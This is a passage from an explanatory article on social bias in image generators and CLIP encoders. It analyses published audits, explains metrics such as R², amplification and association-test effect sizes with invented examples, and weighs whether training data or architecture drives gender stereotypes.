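Part of that result is to be expected from a generator that follows its prompt. When a caption stated gender, the generated person's gender matched the training picture's 98.41% of the time. Captions that don't state gender are a harder test, and for these, amplification averaged 2.05 points, still only about a sixth of the original 12.57. Both figures were statistically different from zero.

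Even the harder test probably underestimates how much the generator adds to a skew. A caption can imply gender without a gender word, as in the team's example, "muscular bearded athlete". The program that recognised gendered first names probably also works less well for non-Western names, so some captions in this group may contain a name that the generator associates with men or women.

Memorisation is another possibility. CompVis's *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* reports that the developers did not remove duplicates from the training data and that the model memorised some of the duplicated images. Prompting the model with a training caption might therefore reproduce the original image, including the person's gender. Seshadri and colleagues call this experiment a lower bound.

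Despite these limits, the results weaken the idea that the network greatly exaggerates whatever it learns. Much of the apparent exaggeration arises because web captions are worded differently from researchers' prompts. This is still an effect of the training data, both its captions and its pictures. Adding many pictures captioned "female engineer" would raise the share of women among LAION's engineers but might do little to change the images a user gets by typing "engineer".

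Matched captions are the better reference for judging how accurately the network learned its data. The comparison with all captions is still useful for checking whether users see as many female engineers as the dataset contains, and by that measure the generator falls well short.

### Occupations that change direction

The averages from Seshadri and colleagues exclude every occupation in which the majority gender differs between the training and generated images, because the formula doesn't account for which gender is in the majority. For example, women made up 65.2% of the supervisors in the training sample but only 18.3% of those Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated with the face prompt. The formula gives this change from a female to a male majority an amplification of 16.5 points, the same result as if the female majority had grown by that amount.

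Such reversals occurred in 14 of the 62 occupations with the face prompt. Women were 30.2% of the surgeons in the training sample and 82.5% of those generated with the face prompt, but only 15.6% of those generated with the portrait prompt.

The absolute difference between the training share and the generated share, calculated from the team's figures for each occupation, averages 30 points in the 14 occupations that changed direction and 12 points in the other 48. Across all 62, it averages 16 points, while the published average amplification for this prompt is 10.24. The published average therefore leaves out the occupations where, on the whole, the output resembles the data least.

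Differences between captions and prompts may explain some of these reversals too. For example, the sampled captions about surgeons may mostly be about named people, while the prompt resembles a stock photo caption. Five occupations reversed direction with all four prompts and in both versions of the model: assistant, author, dentist, painter and supervisor. Seshadri and colleagues say more research is needed to explain these reversals.

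### Predicting the bias of more than 2,000 words

The first two comparisons examined how much the generated images differ from the training data. Girrbach and colleagues used their labels for LAION-400M to test how well the data predict which words the generator associates with women and which with men.

The researchers took words for people from two existing lists. One contains roles and occupations such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", and the other contains mostly descriptive words, grouped under headings such as appearance and healthcare. They kept words that occur at least 100 times in LAION-400M, which left 2,261 from the first list and 356 from the second. For each word, they found the captions that contain it, kept those whose pictures show only women or only men, and calculated the share of these pictures that show women.

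They then gave Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 prompts such as "A picture of a sailor". For each word, they aimed for 100 pictures that showed exactly one person with a recognisable gender, in at most 500 attempts. They then fitted a straight line to predict the share of women in the generated pictures from the share in the training data. They call this relationship first-order bias transfer because it uses only direct co-occurrence between a word and a gender.

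The usual measure of how well such a line fits is

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where yᵢ is the share of women in the generated pictures for word i, ŷᵢ the line's prediction for that word, and ȳ the average over all words. R² is 1 if every word lies exactly on the line, and 0 if the line predicts no better than the average would. For the roles and occupations, it was 0.64 and 0.63 for the two versions of Stable Diffusion. For CLIP models it ranged from 0.57 to 0.71.

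The team summarises these results by saying that the data predict 60 to 70% of the models' gender bias. This percentage refers to variance, or how much the bias differs from word to word. If a generator draws few women for "sailor" and many for "nurse", a line based on the training data accounts for roughly two thirds of such variation. This does not mean that the data caused two thirds of the skew for "sailor", or that a balanced dataset would remove two thirds of it.

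An invented example with four words shows how little R² reveals about the size of a skew:

| Word | Women in training | Women drawn by generator A | Women drawn by generator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Third | 60% | 70% | 40% |
| Fourth | 70% | 90% | 50% |

Generator A doubles every skew. A word that is 10 points from an even split in the training data is 20 points from it in the output, and the average amplification is 15 points. But the line ŷ = 2x − 50, where x is the percentage of women in the training data, predicts the percentage in the output exactly for every word, so R² is 1. For every word, the share of women in Generator B's images is 20 points lower than in the training data. The line ŷ = x − 20 fits these values exactly, so R² is again 1.

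Conversely, if a generator drew too many women for some words and too few for others, with no pattern, R² could be low even though average amplification was close to zero. A high R² is compatible with strong amplification, so the results of Girrbach's team do not conflict with those of Seshadri's.

### What the prediction misses

About a third of the variance in Stable Diffusion's output remains unexplained. Chance can account for little of it, because a share measured on 100 pictures has a standard error of at most 5 points. If the shares for different words have a standard deviation of 25 points, for example, chance contributes at most 5² / 25², or 4%, of the variance. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line raised R² by only one to three points.

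Girrbach and colleagues suggest that indirect associations explain some of the rest, though they did not test this. Suppose that images captioned with "caddie" rarely show a person clearly enough to label, but their captions often mention "golfer", and that images captioned with "golfer" mostly show men. A generator could then learn to draw caddies as men, even though a direct count for "caddie" would find almost no people to label.

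Their count also includes captions that state gender, although the prompts do not. This may reduce R² less than one would expect. If captions mention the rarer gender at a similar rate for most words, the training shares move closer to 50% in a regular way, and a steeper fitted line can compensate. Only irregular differences between words would weaken the prediction.

The results for CLIP provide a useful check, because the team used versions that other researchers had trained on LAION-400M itself. CLIP does not draw pictures, so they measured its bias by comparing each word's embedding with those of pictures of women and of men:

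d = (average similarity to women − average similarity to men) / standard deviation

R² was 0.71 when the pictures of women and men came from LAION-400M, and 0.57 and 0.64 with two other sets of pictures, so the choice of test pictures alone changed R² by up to 0.14. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models. These models were trained on the same dataset that the team had counted, so the relationship does not come from comparing a generator with the wrong data.

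The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions combined the chosen words with pictures of people who were not White. The claim that LAION's pictures predict a model's bias therefore has support only for gender, even though the audits of the same dataset found large racial differences.

### The data that Stable Diffusion really learned from

None of these comparisons used the exact mix of images that trained Stable Diffusion. Girrbach and colleagues counted people in LAION-400M, while Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B. They expected the two datasets to be similar. Friedrich's and Seshadri's teams took their images from the English part of LAION-5B, which is closer to the actual training data, but training did not use all of those images equally often.

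According to CompVis, Stable Diffusion 1.1 trained for 237,000 steps on LAION's full English set and 194,000 on high-resolution pictures. Version 1.4 added 740,000 steps on pictures from LAION's aesthetic subset, which makes up 63% of its total training steps, compared with 20% for the full English set. The aesthetic filter can change the balance between women and men, so the share of women among engineers in the images used for training may differ from the share in a random sample of captions.

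This may matter little for the differences between words, since versions 1.1 and 1.4 had almost the same R² even though only 1.4 had trained on the filtered pictures. But as the invented example shows, R² would not reveal a change that moved all words in the same direction.

The labels are another source of error. Each team used the same or closely related programs to label both sets of pictures, and errors that occur in both can make the sets look more alike than they are. Friedrich's team used FairFace on both, and Seshadri's used CLIP. Girrbach's team labelled the generated pictures with InternVL3-2B, one of the three models whose labels had trained their classifier for LAION. They noticed that this classifier sometimes relied on clothing when most of a person was hidden. If a program labels anyone in a hard hat as a man, it will overcount men among the engineers in both the training data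 and the output. Seshadri's check against human labels makes a large error of this kind unlikely in their study.

### The text encoder as an alternative explanation

Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 1.5 all use CLIP's text encoder, so its bias is a possible confounder in all three comparisons. An R² of 0.64 could arise because the generator learned gender associations from LAION, because the encoder learned similar ones from another part of the web, or both. The small amplification that remained after Seshadri and colleagues matched captions and prompts could also come from the encoder or from the generator's main network, and they say that they cannot separate the encoder's contribution. In *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness*, the journal version of *Fair Diffusion*, Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2024) also found it difficult to attribute the difference between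 data and output to any single component. Generating more images with the same model would not help, because its encoder and training data would stay the same.

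## Comparing the output of many image generators

Researchers can give the same prompts to many generators instead of studying Stable Diffusion alone. If a diffusion model and an autoregressive model both depict engineers mostly as men, the bias seems unlikely to come from how they build an image and more likely to come from the web pictures and captions both were trained on. This inference assumes that the generators have little in common apart from their training data.

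An early comparison, *Stable Bias* (Luccioni et al., 2023), tested DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2. All three models under-represented marginalised groups, to different degrees. But all three are diffusion models that rely on a version of CLIP, so their shared bias could come from web data, the diffusion process or CLIP.

### Six diffusion models and one outlier

In *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) compared six publicly downloadable diffusion models. They prompted each model for portraits of people in five hospital jobs, either with no adjective or with "aesthetic", "beautiful", "corporate" or "neutral". They made 100 images for each combination of model, job and wording, 15,000 in total, and labelled each person's gender themselves. The table gives the percentage of men, averaged over the five wordings.

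| Generator | Surgeon | Cardiologist | Hospital director | Paramedic | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanImage 2.1 | 100 | 93 | 85 | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen-Image | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 0 |
| HiDream-I1-dev | 100 | 96 | 43 | 93 | 0 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 97 | 93 | 82 | 63 | 0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 92 | 92 | 85 | 67 | 0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 23 | 73 | 17 | 9 | 0 |

None of the 3,000 nurses was a man. The paper's abstract says surgeons were predominantly male in all the models, but FLUX.1-dev, from Black Forest Labs, generated mostly female surgeons.

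FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 both use flow matching and combine CLIP and T5 text encoders. Yet 23% of the surgeons generated by one model were male, compared with 92% for the other, so a similar design and encoders do not guarantee a similar bias. The difference could come from the training images, the captions or the later tuning, and neither developer has published its training data.

A second audit, *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026), found the same lean. It used five generators to make 21,140 images of people in 151 occupations, with English and German prompts, and labelled the faces with FairFace. FLUX.1-dev generated more women than men overall, though it was close to even when an English prompt only named the job. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and Playground v2.5, also diffusion models, generated mostly men, as did Midjourney 6.1, whose architecture is undisclosed. DALL-E 3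 was about even. Whatever changed FLUX.1-dev's depiction of women did not make its images more diverse in general. With English prompts, 87% of its faces were White, a higher share than for any other generator except Playground (91%).

Two image generators can show the same gender bias with one prompt and opposite biases when an adjective is added, so an audit's findings can depend on which prompt it uses. When Vandewiele's team asked for a paramedic without an adjective in the prompt, 100% of HunyuanImage's images and 82% of Stable Diffusion XL's showed men. When they asked for a "beautiful" portrait of a paramedic, HunyuanImage's share stayed at 100%, but Stable Diffusion XL's fell to 20%.

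HunyuanImage and Qwen-Image responded least to the adjectives, and both use the same language model, Qwen2.5-VL, as a text encoder. The shared encoder might be why, but six models are too few to tell. HiDream, which uses four other encoders, generated only male surgeons whatever the adjective.

### Diffusion models against autoregressive models

Comparisons among diffusion models cannot test whether bias persists when the architecture changes. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) makes a wider comparison. Contreras works for Aymara, a company that sells evaluations of AI systems, and used its software to write 75 prompts, 25 each for jobs held mostly by men, jobs held mostly by women, and jobs with no strong gender association. Thirteen commercial models each generated one image per prompt, apart from ten refusals, for a total of 965 images.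 An automated judge classified each image by whether it showed a man, and a person who checked 140 of the images agreed on 135.

Contreras does not state the architectures, so the second column below follows the developers' own descriptions. The other columns give the percentage of men.

| Generator | Type | Male-dominated jobs | Other jobs | Female-dominated jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1 (OpenAI) | Autoregressive | 96 | 88 | 16 |
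| Grok 2 (xAI) | Autoregressive | 100 | 84 | 24 |
| FLUX1.1 [pro] and Ultra (Black Forest Labs) | Diffusion | 100 | 80 | 28 |
| Wan 2.2 Plus (Alibaba) | Diffusion | 92 | 88 | 24 |
| Wan 2.2 Flash (Alibaba) | Diffusion | 100 | 80 | 32 |
| Imagen 4 and Ultra (Google) | Diffusion | 96 | 44 | 16 |
| Imagen 4 Fast (Google) | Diffusion | 88 | 60 | 24 |
| Titan v2 (Amazon) | Diffusion | 75 | 60 | 20 |
| Nova Canvas (Amazon) | Diffusion | 64 | 44 | 37.5 |
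| Recraft V3 (Recraft) | Undisclosed | 100 | 96 | 24 |
| Gen-4 (Runway) | Undisclosed | 96 | 40 | 4 |

GPT Image 1 generates images autoregressively and Wan 2.2 Plus uses diffusion, yet their results differ by at most eight percentage points in any column, or two images out of 25. If only one method caused the stereotypes, models that use the other should not show them. The similar results are therefore reasonable evidence against blaming either method alone.

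The generators differ much more on jobs without a strong gender association. Imagen 4 drew 44% men for these jobs and Recraft V3 drew 96%, although both drew almost only men for male-dominated jobs. The gender drawn by default thus seems to vary more across generators than occupational stereotypes do. The overall share of men does not distinguish between the two. Gen-4 had the lowest overall share, 46.7%, which looks balanced, but it also had the widest gap in that share between male-dominated and female-dominated jobs.

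The effective sample is smaller than 13 models because they come from eight developers, and sister products such as the two versions of FLUX1.1 gave identical results. With 25 images per cell, the standard error can reach ten percentage points. Nova Canvas was the only model without a statistically significant difference between male-dominated and female-dominated jobs. However, its gap was 26.5 points with a margin of error of about 27, so it could have no stereotypes or fairly strong ones.

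Contreras also concludes that the models amplify the imbalances of the American workforce. This is right for male-dominated jobs, where 93.0% of the images showed men, compared with 81.1% of workers. Contreras reports that men were under-represented in the images of female-dominated jobs, but the paper's averages are 22.5% men in the images and 17.0% in the workforce, so if anything the models weakened that imbalance.

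FLUX1.1 generated a man for every male-dominated job, while its predecessor FLUX.1-dev generated mostly female surgeons. The company may have changed the training data or the tuning between versions. The prompts also differed, since Vandewiele's team asked for portraits and Contreras asked for people at work. That difference can change the results a great deal, as it did for Stable Diffusion 1.4's images of lawyers.

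### Where a stereotype's content comes from

Wodziński, Rządeczka and colleagues compared architectures on a different set of stereotypes in *Visual Stereotypes of Autism Spectrum*. They gave 53 prompts about autism to Janus-Pro (an autoregressive unified model), three diffusion models (Stable Diffusion, Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX), DALL-E 3 (which OpenAI has described as a diffusion model) and Midjourney. They tested older and newer versions between 2024 and 2025. Trained raters checked each picture for ten stereotypes, including puzzle pieces, the colour blue, isolation, and people who were mostly male, White or children.

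The newer versions averaged between 2.7 and 4.2 stereotypes per picture, with Janus-Pro in the middle at 3.3. The paper gives the highest average to Midjourney in one place and to FLUX in another, so its ranking is unreliable, but the range is narrow either way. Prompts that left out autism, or replaced it with "neurotypicality", produced far fewer of these stereotypes.

The puzzle pieces are informative because they are a specific cultural symbol, which a generator can only have learned from pictures or text. No untrained network, whether diffusion or autoregressive, links autism with puzzles. The same reasoning applies to the depiction of surgeons as men. The content of a stereotype must come from data of some kind, while its strength can depend on how the model learns and samples, and audits of output measure content and strength together.

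Wodziński and colleagues attribute the bias to biased training datasets but don't test that explanation. Even if training data is the cause, it need not be the image-text pairs scraped from the web. Janus-Pro's developers added 72 million synthetic images to its training data. If a diffusion model produced them, Janus-Pro could have learned that model's biases from them. Those biases might still have come from the web originally, but finding them in both Janus-Pro and diffusion models would no longer be independent evidence of that.

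### GPT and Gemini image models in 2026

*Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-Image-1.5, GPT-Image-2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, Gemini 3 Pro Image and two diffusion models, FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion XL. The architectures of the GPT and Gemini models are undisclosed, but *Guess the Unified Model* (Cekinmez, Mitsuhashi and colleagues, 2026) classes earlier models from both families as unified.

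Each of the 140 prompts described two people without saying which of them had a particular trait or problem. One prompt involved a truck driver and an optometrist, one of whom fails to help with an event. Park's team asked for a photo, a storyboard and a four-panel comic, then recorded whether the image assigned the trait or problem to the person a stereotype would suggest, the other person, or neither. On average, the GPT and Gemini models followed the stereotype in 25.9% of photos, 35.5% of storyboards and 44.1% of comics.

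The team interprets this as bias that is hidden in photos but visible in comics. Their figures for English prompts support a weaker conclusion. The share of images that favoured neither person fell from about 66% in photos to 17% in comics, because someone in a story has to fill the role. In the English comics, the four models followed the stereotype in about 42% of cases and reversed it in about 41%, so there was almost no lean. With Korean prompts, the comics did lean towards the stereotype, following it in about 46% of cases and reversing it in about 34%.

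The two companies' models behaved alike, but they share more than web data. Both probably rely on large language models, and both companies tune their models to avoid offensive output. Park's team saw signs of this tuning, including a comic whose narration rejected a stereotype about body shape. They also gave the original story-writing task to the companies' text models, which followed stereotypes about as often as the image models did in photos. The similar behavior could therefore come from a language model. Liu and colleagues' probe of a unified model tests this kind of explanation more directly by looking inside the model.

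FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion XL scored close to zero for bias in this audit because they followed the prompts so poorly that 93.6% of their images favoured neither person. Their scores are therefore a poor basis for comparing architectures, and the hospital portraits contradict the idea that diffusion models are nearly free of bias.

### What generators share besides web data

If two generators show the same bias, several explanations compete with a shared set of web pairs:

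- They use the same text encoder, or encoders with similar training. A regression over many encoders can examine this separately.
- Their developers rewrote the captions with similar captioning models.
- One learned from images that the other, or a third generator, had produced.
- Their developers tuned them towards similar preference scores, which may reward the same typical faces.
- Their samplers both favour the most common kind of picture.

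Several of these also trace back indirectly to web data, since encoders, captioning models and preference models were trained on it too. If the bias is in a shared encoder, balancing the generator's own training images may do little to remove it.

A difference between two generators is just as hard to interpret, because it might come from their architectures or from any item on the list. Even models of one broad type can differ greatly. Cekinmez and colleagues gave the same prompts to five open unified models and trained a classifier to recognise which model had made each image. With 25,000 training images per model, the classifier was right 99.9% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It was still right 73% of the time after they had randomly shuffled the pixels, which means much of the difference is in colour. These results show that each developer's choices strongly affect the output,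 though they don't measure whether a model draws more men.

Differences within a single generator can be larger than those between generators. Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, asked three systems for a "color portrait photograph" of a person, a warm person and a competent person, 64 times each. The table gives the percentage of women in the resulting images.

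| Generator | Type | "Person" | "Warm person" | "Competent person" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | Diffusion | 48 | 45 | 28 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Diffusion | 88 | 81 | 0 |
| Midjourney 6.1 | Undisclosed | 84 | 88 | 42 |

Adding one word to the prompt reduced the share of women in Stable Diffusion XL's images from 88% to zero, with the data, architecture and sampler unchanged. The result for "person" also conflicts with Contreras's conclusion that the default person in these models is male. Weinmann and colleagues suggest that measures against bias may have overcorrected for it. Another possibility is that many pictures captioned with words such as "portrait" show women posing, which women do more often than men in Google Conceptual Captions.

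### A hundred models and prompts without people

The largest audit does not measure social bias at all. For *Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) tested 103 models from Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. All of them are diffusion models, released between August 2022 and December 2024. Each drew 100 everyday objects three times. The team then combined three measures into one score:

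B = −[ln D + ln(1 − H) + ln(1 − M)]

D is larger when the unrequested objects in the pictures are more varied. H is the mismatch between the objects in the prompt and those in the picture. If the prompt asks for an apple and the picture shows an apple and a tree, one of the two objects matches, so H is 0.5. M is the share of pictures in which a classifier fails to find the requested object. A lower B means less bias in this sense.

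General-purpose models averaged −1.60 and photorealistic ones −1.59, compared with −1.16 for art models and −1.15 for anime models. Many of the art and anime models are existing generators that hobbyists tuned on a particular style. A model tuned on Pokémon pictures scores badly because it draws Pokémon whatever the prompt. The result shows that a little further training can greatly change a generator's output without changing its architecture. It does not show that art models depict women or minorities less fairly.

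Vice and colleagues also report that general-purpose models became less biased over time. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored −1.64, version 2.1 −1.69 and version 3.5 Large −1.77. Stable Diffusion XL, released between the last two, was more biased than all three at −1.45. The improvement from 1.4 to 3.5 Large came from fewer mismatched objects, while the variety of unrequested objects fell slightly. This improvement in objects is compatible with Gupta and Brown's finding that the engineers in generated images remained about 96% male across successive versions of Stable Diffusion.

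One argument that the bias comes from training data also uses prompts without people. Suppose a generator produces heavily skewed pictures of doctors but gets low bias scores for animals and landscapes. According to the argument, the same network produced both, so the cause must be the data on people rather than the architecture.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because an architecture or a sampler may exaggerate only those skews that the data already contain. Take an invented generator that turns a share p in its training data into

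p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

in its output. If two kinds of animal each make up 50% of the relevant training pictures, each also makes up 50% of the output, and the generator looks fair. If 80% of the training pictures of doctors show men, the output shows 94% men. The data supply 30 points of that skew and the generator adds another 14, although it treats animals and doctors in exactly the same way.

The scores aren't comparable either. Bias in pictures of doctors usually means an uneven split between men and women, while a score for animals may reflect the number of species or whether the requested background appears. A proper test would compare each species' share of the training data with its share of the output, then do the same for men and women. If the generator exaggerated the share of common species as much as that of the more common gender, that would suggest the network or the sampler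 was causing the exaggeration.

### Rewritten prompts in commercial products

People who audit commercial products often don't know what prompt the image generator received. Vandewiele and colleagues left out DALL-E 3 for this reason. OpenAI's system rewrites the user's prompt before generating an image, and Klassert and colleagues found that it also translates German prompts into English. This may explain why switching from English to German prompts raised the share of White faces from 68% to 97% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, but only from 43% to 46% in DALL-E 3. The DALL-E 3 image generator may be no better at handling German, since it probably never received a German prompt.

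The best-known case of a company intervening in its image generator's output is Google's Gemini. In February 2024, Google suspended Gemini's generation of images of people after users got results that included people of colour in German Second World War uniforms. Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people and had not accounted for prompts where this was inappropriate. Many observers suspected that the system was adding words about ethnicity and gender to users' prompts. Under either explanation, the images reflected Google's decision far more than the balance of its training data, which surely contained few such soldiers.

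Prompt rewriting can hide a bias that the network still has. If a language model adds "female" to half of all prompts for an engineer, the product will draw about 50% women even if the network draws 3% without the rewriting. Contreras considers this kind of rewriting the most likely reason for Nova Canvas's balanced results, but there is no way to check this from the images alone. Rewriting can also make two unrelated image generators look misleadingly alike if similar language models write their prompts.

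Such corrections can have side effects. *BiasIG* (2026), a benchmark with 47,040 prompts, tested eight generators and three methods for reducing bias, and found that interventions on one attribute often shifted unrelated ones. An unusual racial balance in a product's output could therefore result from an attempt to balance gender.

### What developers disclose about training data

The shared-cause inference would be easier to test if developers disclosed which training data their generators share. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can include large image generators, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template for these summaries covers the main public datasets, the most heavily scraped web domains, the broad size of the data and any synthetic data from other models. Providers of models on the market before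 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

A completed summary could show that two generators were both trained on LAION, or that one was trained on another's images. That would help identify generators whose agreement means little because they are not independent. But the template does not require developers to report how many women appear in the pictures of engineers, how the captions describe them, or how often each picture was used in training. Two developers could list the same domains and still have trained on very different depictions of engineers, depending on how they filtered the pictures and rewrote the captions.

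## Comparing image-text encoders by dataset and architecture

A shared text encoder is one reason two generators can show the same bias, and encoders are easier to study than whole generators. OpenAI has released nine CLIP models. OpenCLIP, an open project that trains models of the same type, offers many more, mostly with known training data. Researchers can therefore compare encoders with different training datasets or architectures without training any themselves.

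Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison of this kind in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*. They compared 131 CLIP models, which cover 26 datasets and 55 architectures and have between 102 million and 5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). They conclude that the choice of dataset best predicts an encoder's bias and that architecture has minimal impact. This is the most direct statistical attempt to separate the effects of data and architecture, but how widely the conclusion applies depends on what the team measured and how much the 131 models differ.

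### Association tests

In psychology, an implicit association test times how quickly people pair a social group with pleasant or unpleasant words. An embedding association test replaces the reaction times with the cosine similarity between embeddings. It needs two sets of targets, X and Y (pictures of women and of men, for example), and two sets of attributes, A (pleasant) and B (unpleasant). Each target w gets a score for its lean towards the pleasant set:

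s(w) = average cos(w, a) over A − average cos(w, b) over B

The effect size d compares the two groups of targets:

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

Here is an invented example with four pictures:

| Picture | Similarity to pleasant words | Similarity to unpleasant words | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| First woman | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Second woman | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
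| First man | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Second man | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

The women average 0.04 and the men 0.02. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.0224, so d = 0.02 / 0.0224 = 0.89. If every score were ten times smaller, d would still be 0.89, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. A large d means that the encoder separates the two groups cleanly, even if the difference in similarity is tiny. With groups of equal size, d cannot exceed 2.

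Ghate and colleagues ran 26 such tests, using either text or pictures for the targets and for the attributes. The pleasant pictures mostly show lakes, dogs, babies and fireworks, and the unpleasant ones include fires, wars and dead bodies. In each test, a positive d means that the first group is closer to the pleasant set, which is the direction the team expected from research on people.

| Targets | Tests | Average d | Standard deviation |
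|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | 4 | 1.34 | 0.45 |
| Musical instruments and weapons | 4 | 1.49 | 0.39 |
| European Americans and African Americans | 8 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Women and men | 6 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Young and old people | 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 |

The expected gender bias is that women seem more pleasant than men. None of the tests involves occupations, so none measures whether an encoder links engineers with men.

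The average for age is near zero because the tests gave opposite results. The models placed older people closer to the pleasant set when the targets were pictures of people, but placed younger people closer when the targets were names. *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (2024) reports a similar conflict for gender and science in a CLIP model, with a large, significant negative effect in the text embeddings and a small, non-significant positive one in the image embeddings.

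Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, had tried an association test on CLIP but rejected it because the sign of the result differed between two face datasets and could flip with small changes in the sentences' wording. Ghate's team chose new attributes that people had rated for pleasantness, which reduced the variance of the effect size d by about a third in text-only tests but by less than 5% overall. The instability Berg's team noticed may therefore account for some of the variation between models.

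### The regression

With 131 models and 26 tests, Ghate and colleagues had 3,406 values of d. They used a mixed-effects regression, which estimates how much each property of a model adds to d while allowing different tests to have different starting levels:

d_ij = β₀ + β₁ log(parameters) + β₂ (architecture) + β₃ (dataset) + β₄ log(dataset size) + u₀ⱼ + u₁ⱼ log(parameters) + u₂ⱼ log(dataset size) + ε_ij

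Each measurement i belongs to a group j, such as all the tests that compare pictures of flowers and insects with pleasant and unpleasant words. The β terms are the same for every group. The u terms let groups differ in their baseline and in how strongly the size of the model or the dataset affects their results. The ε term is the remaining unexplained variation.

A regression can only estimate a dataset's effect relative to a reference dataset. The team chose CC12M, a set of 12 million image-text pairs from the web, as the reference because they expected it to have the least bias. DFN's coefficient is 0.608, so if the regression predicts a d of 0.25 for a model trained on CC12M, it predicts 0.25 + 0.608 ≈ 0.86 for an otherwise identical model trained on DFN.

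| Dataset family | How its makers selected the pairs | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| DFN | Neural networks built for filtering chose them from CommonPool | 0.608 |
| CommonPool | Web pairs, in several sizes and versions | 0.399 |
| Merged2B | A mix of public datasets | 0.396 |
| WebLI | Filtered web pairs in over 100 languages | 0.387 |
| DataComp | A high-quality subset of CommonPool | 0.360 |
| OpenAI's dataset | Texts that matched a list of queries | 0.351 |
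| LAION | Web pairs with a high CLIP similarity | 0.333 |
| MetaCLIP | Web pairs balanced across a list of queries like OpenAI's | 0.314 |
| YFCC15M | Flickr photos with English titles or descriptions | 0.233 |
| CC12M | Filtered web pairs without personal names | 0 (reference) |

The first eight coefficients have p-values below 0.01, the threshold that Ghate and colleagues used. A p-value is the probability of getting a coefficient at least this far from zero if the true effect were zero. None of the coefficients for architecture family, number of parameters (0.010, p = 0.59) or dataset size (0.062, p = 0.037) met the threshold.

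The contrast between data and architecture is weaker than it looks from these p-values. The coefficients for seven of the eight significant dataset families, from MetaCLIP to CommonPool, lie within 0.085 of each other, and each has a standard error of about 0.1. The team does not report whether these seven families differ from one another. The seven architecture families in the results range from 0.062 to 0.158 above their own reference, a spread of 0.096. So apart from DFN at the top and the two smallest datasets at the bottom, the datasets differ from each other about as little as the architectures do.

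Much therefore depends on why CC12M has the lowest coefficient. Its makers replaced people's names with a placeholder, and Ghate and colleagues suggest that this removed some of the signals about social groups. That would directly affect the tests that use personal names as targets. But CC12M is also the smallest of the 26 datasets, and YFCC15M, with the next lowest coefficient, has only 15 million pairs. An encoder trained on few pairs may have weak associations of every kind. The regression includes dataset size, but it can separate size from source only where one family has models trained on different amounts of data.

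Models in the same dataset family can also share more than their training data. The Merged2B models, for instance, started from the representations of an earlier model, EVA, rather than from random weights. Some of the regression coefficient for Merged2B could therefore reflect EVA or other details of the training rather than the dataset.

There are also far fewer than 3,406 independent observations, because each model contributes 26 values of d. The regression has no term for the individual model, so a quirk of one model can count 26 times. This probably makes the p-values too small for both datasets and architectures.

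### Filtering for performance

Ghate and colleagues also conclude that datasets filtered to improve performance tend to produce more biased encoders. Their main evidence is DFN, which has the highest coefficient by a wide margin. An encoder trained on the larger version of DFN correctly classified 84.4% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard benchmark, without training on it.

DataComp and DFN were both selected from CommonPool, which makes the three useful to compare. DFN's coefficient is 0.209 higher than CommonPool's, but DataComp's is 0.039 lower. If filtering for performance always increased bias, DataComp's coefficient should also be higher. However, some models in the CommonPool family were trained on filtered versions, so it is not a purely unfiltered baseline. MetaCLIP is another exception to the pattern. Encoders trained on it beat OpenAI's original models of the same architecture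 on ImageNet, yet it has the lowest coefficient of the large datasets.

The word "bias" is also misleading for eight of the 26 tests. These are about flowers, insects, instruments and weapons, and a high d on them is mostly a sign that the encoder understands the pictures and words. When the team compared d with performance on 35 tasks, the correlation was 0.44 to 0.69 for flowers and insects and 0.71 to 0.82 for instruments and weapons. For race, it was significant only when targets and attributes were both pictures (0.35). For gender, it was negative in two of the four combinations (−0.51 and −0.27), so better-performing models associated women less strongly with pleasantness, relative to men.

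The regression gives each dataset a single coefficient for all the tests. A filter that removes badly matched captions could strengthen an encoder's association between flowers and pleasantness, and that alone would raise DFN's coefficient. The coefficient is also hard to interpret because about a fifth of the d values were negative, and for those an increase towards zero means less bias. Ghate and colleagues do not report a separate regression of the absolute value of d for the tests about people, which would show whether DFN makes encoders more prejudiced.

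It is still plausible that filters increase social bias. Schuhmann and colleagues warned in their LAION-5B paper that selecting pairs by cosine similarity might exacerbate CLIP's existing biases. The audit in *Who's in and who's out* supports this warning. It found that a CLIP filter removed data about some already under-represented groups at higher rates. It also notes that dataset makers choose filters for accuracy on benchmarks such as ImageNet, which do not penalise a filter for removing one group more than another. But the audit did not train encoders on the data before and after filtering, and DFN used different filtering networks.

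### Does more data mean more bias?

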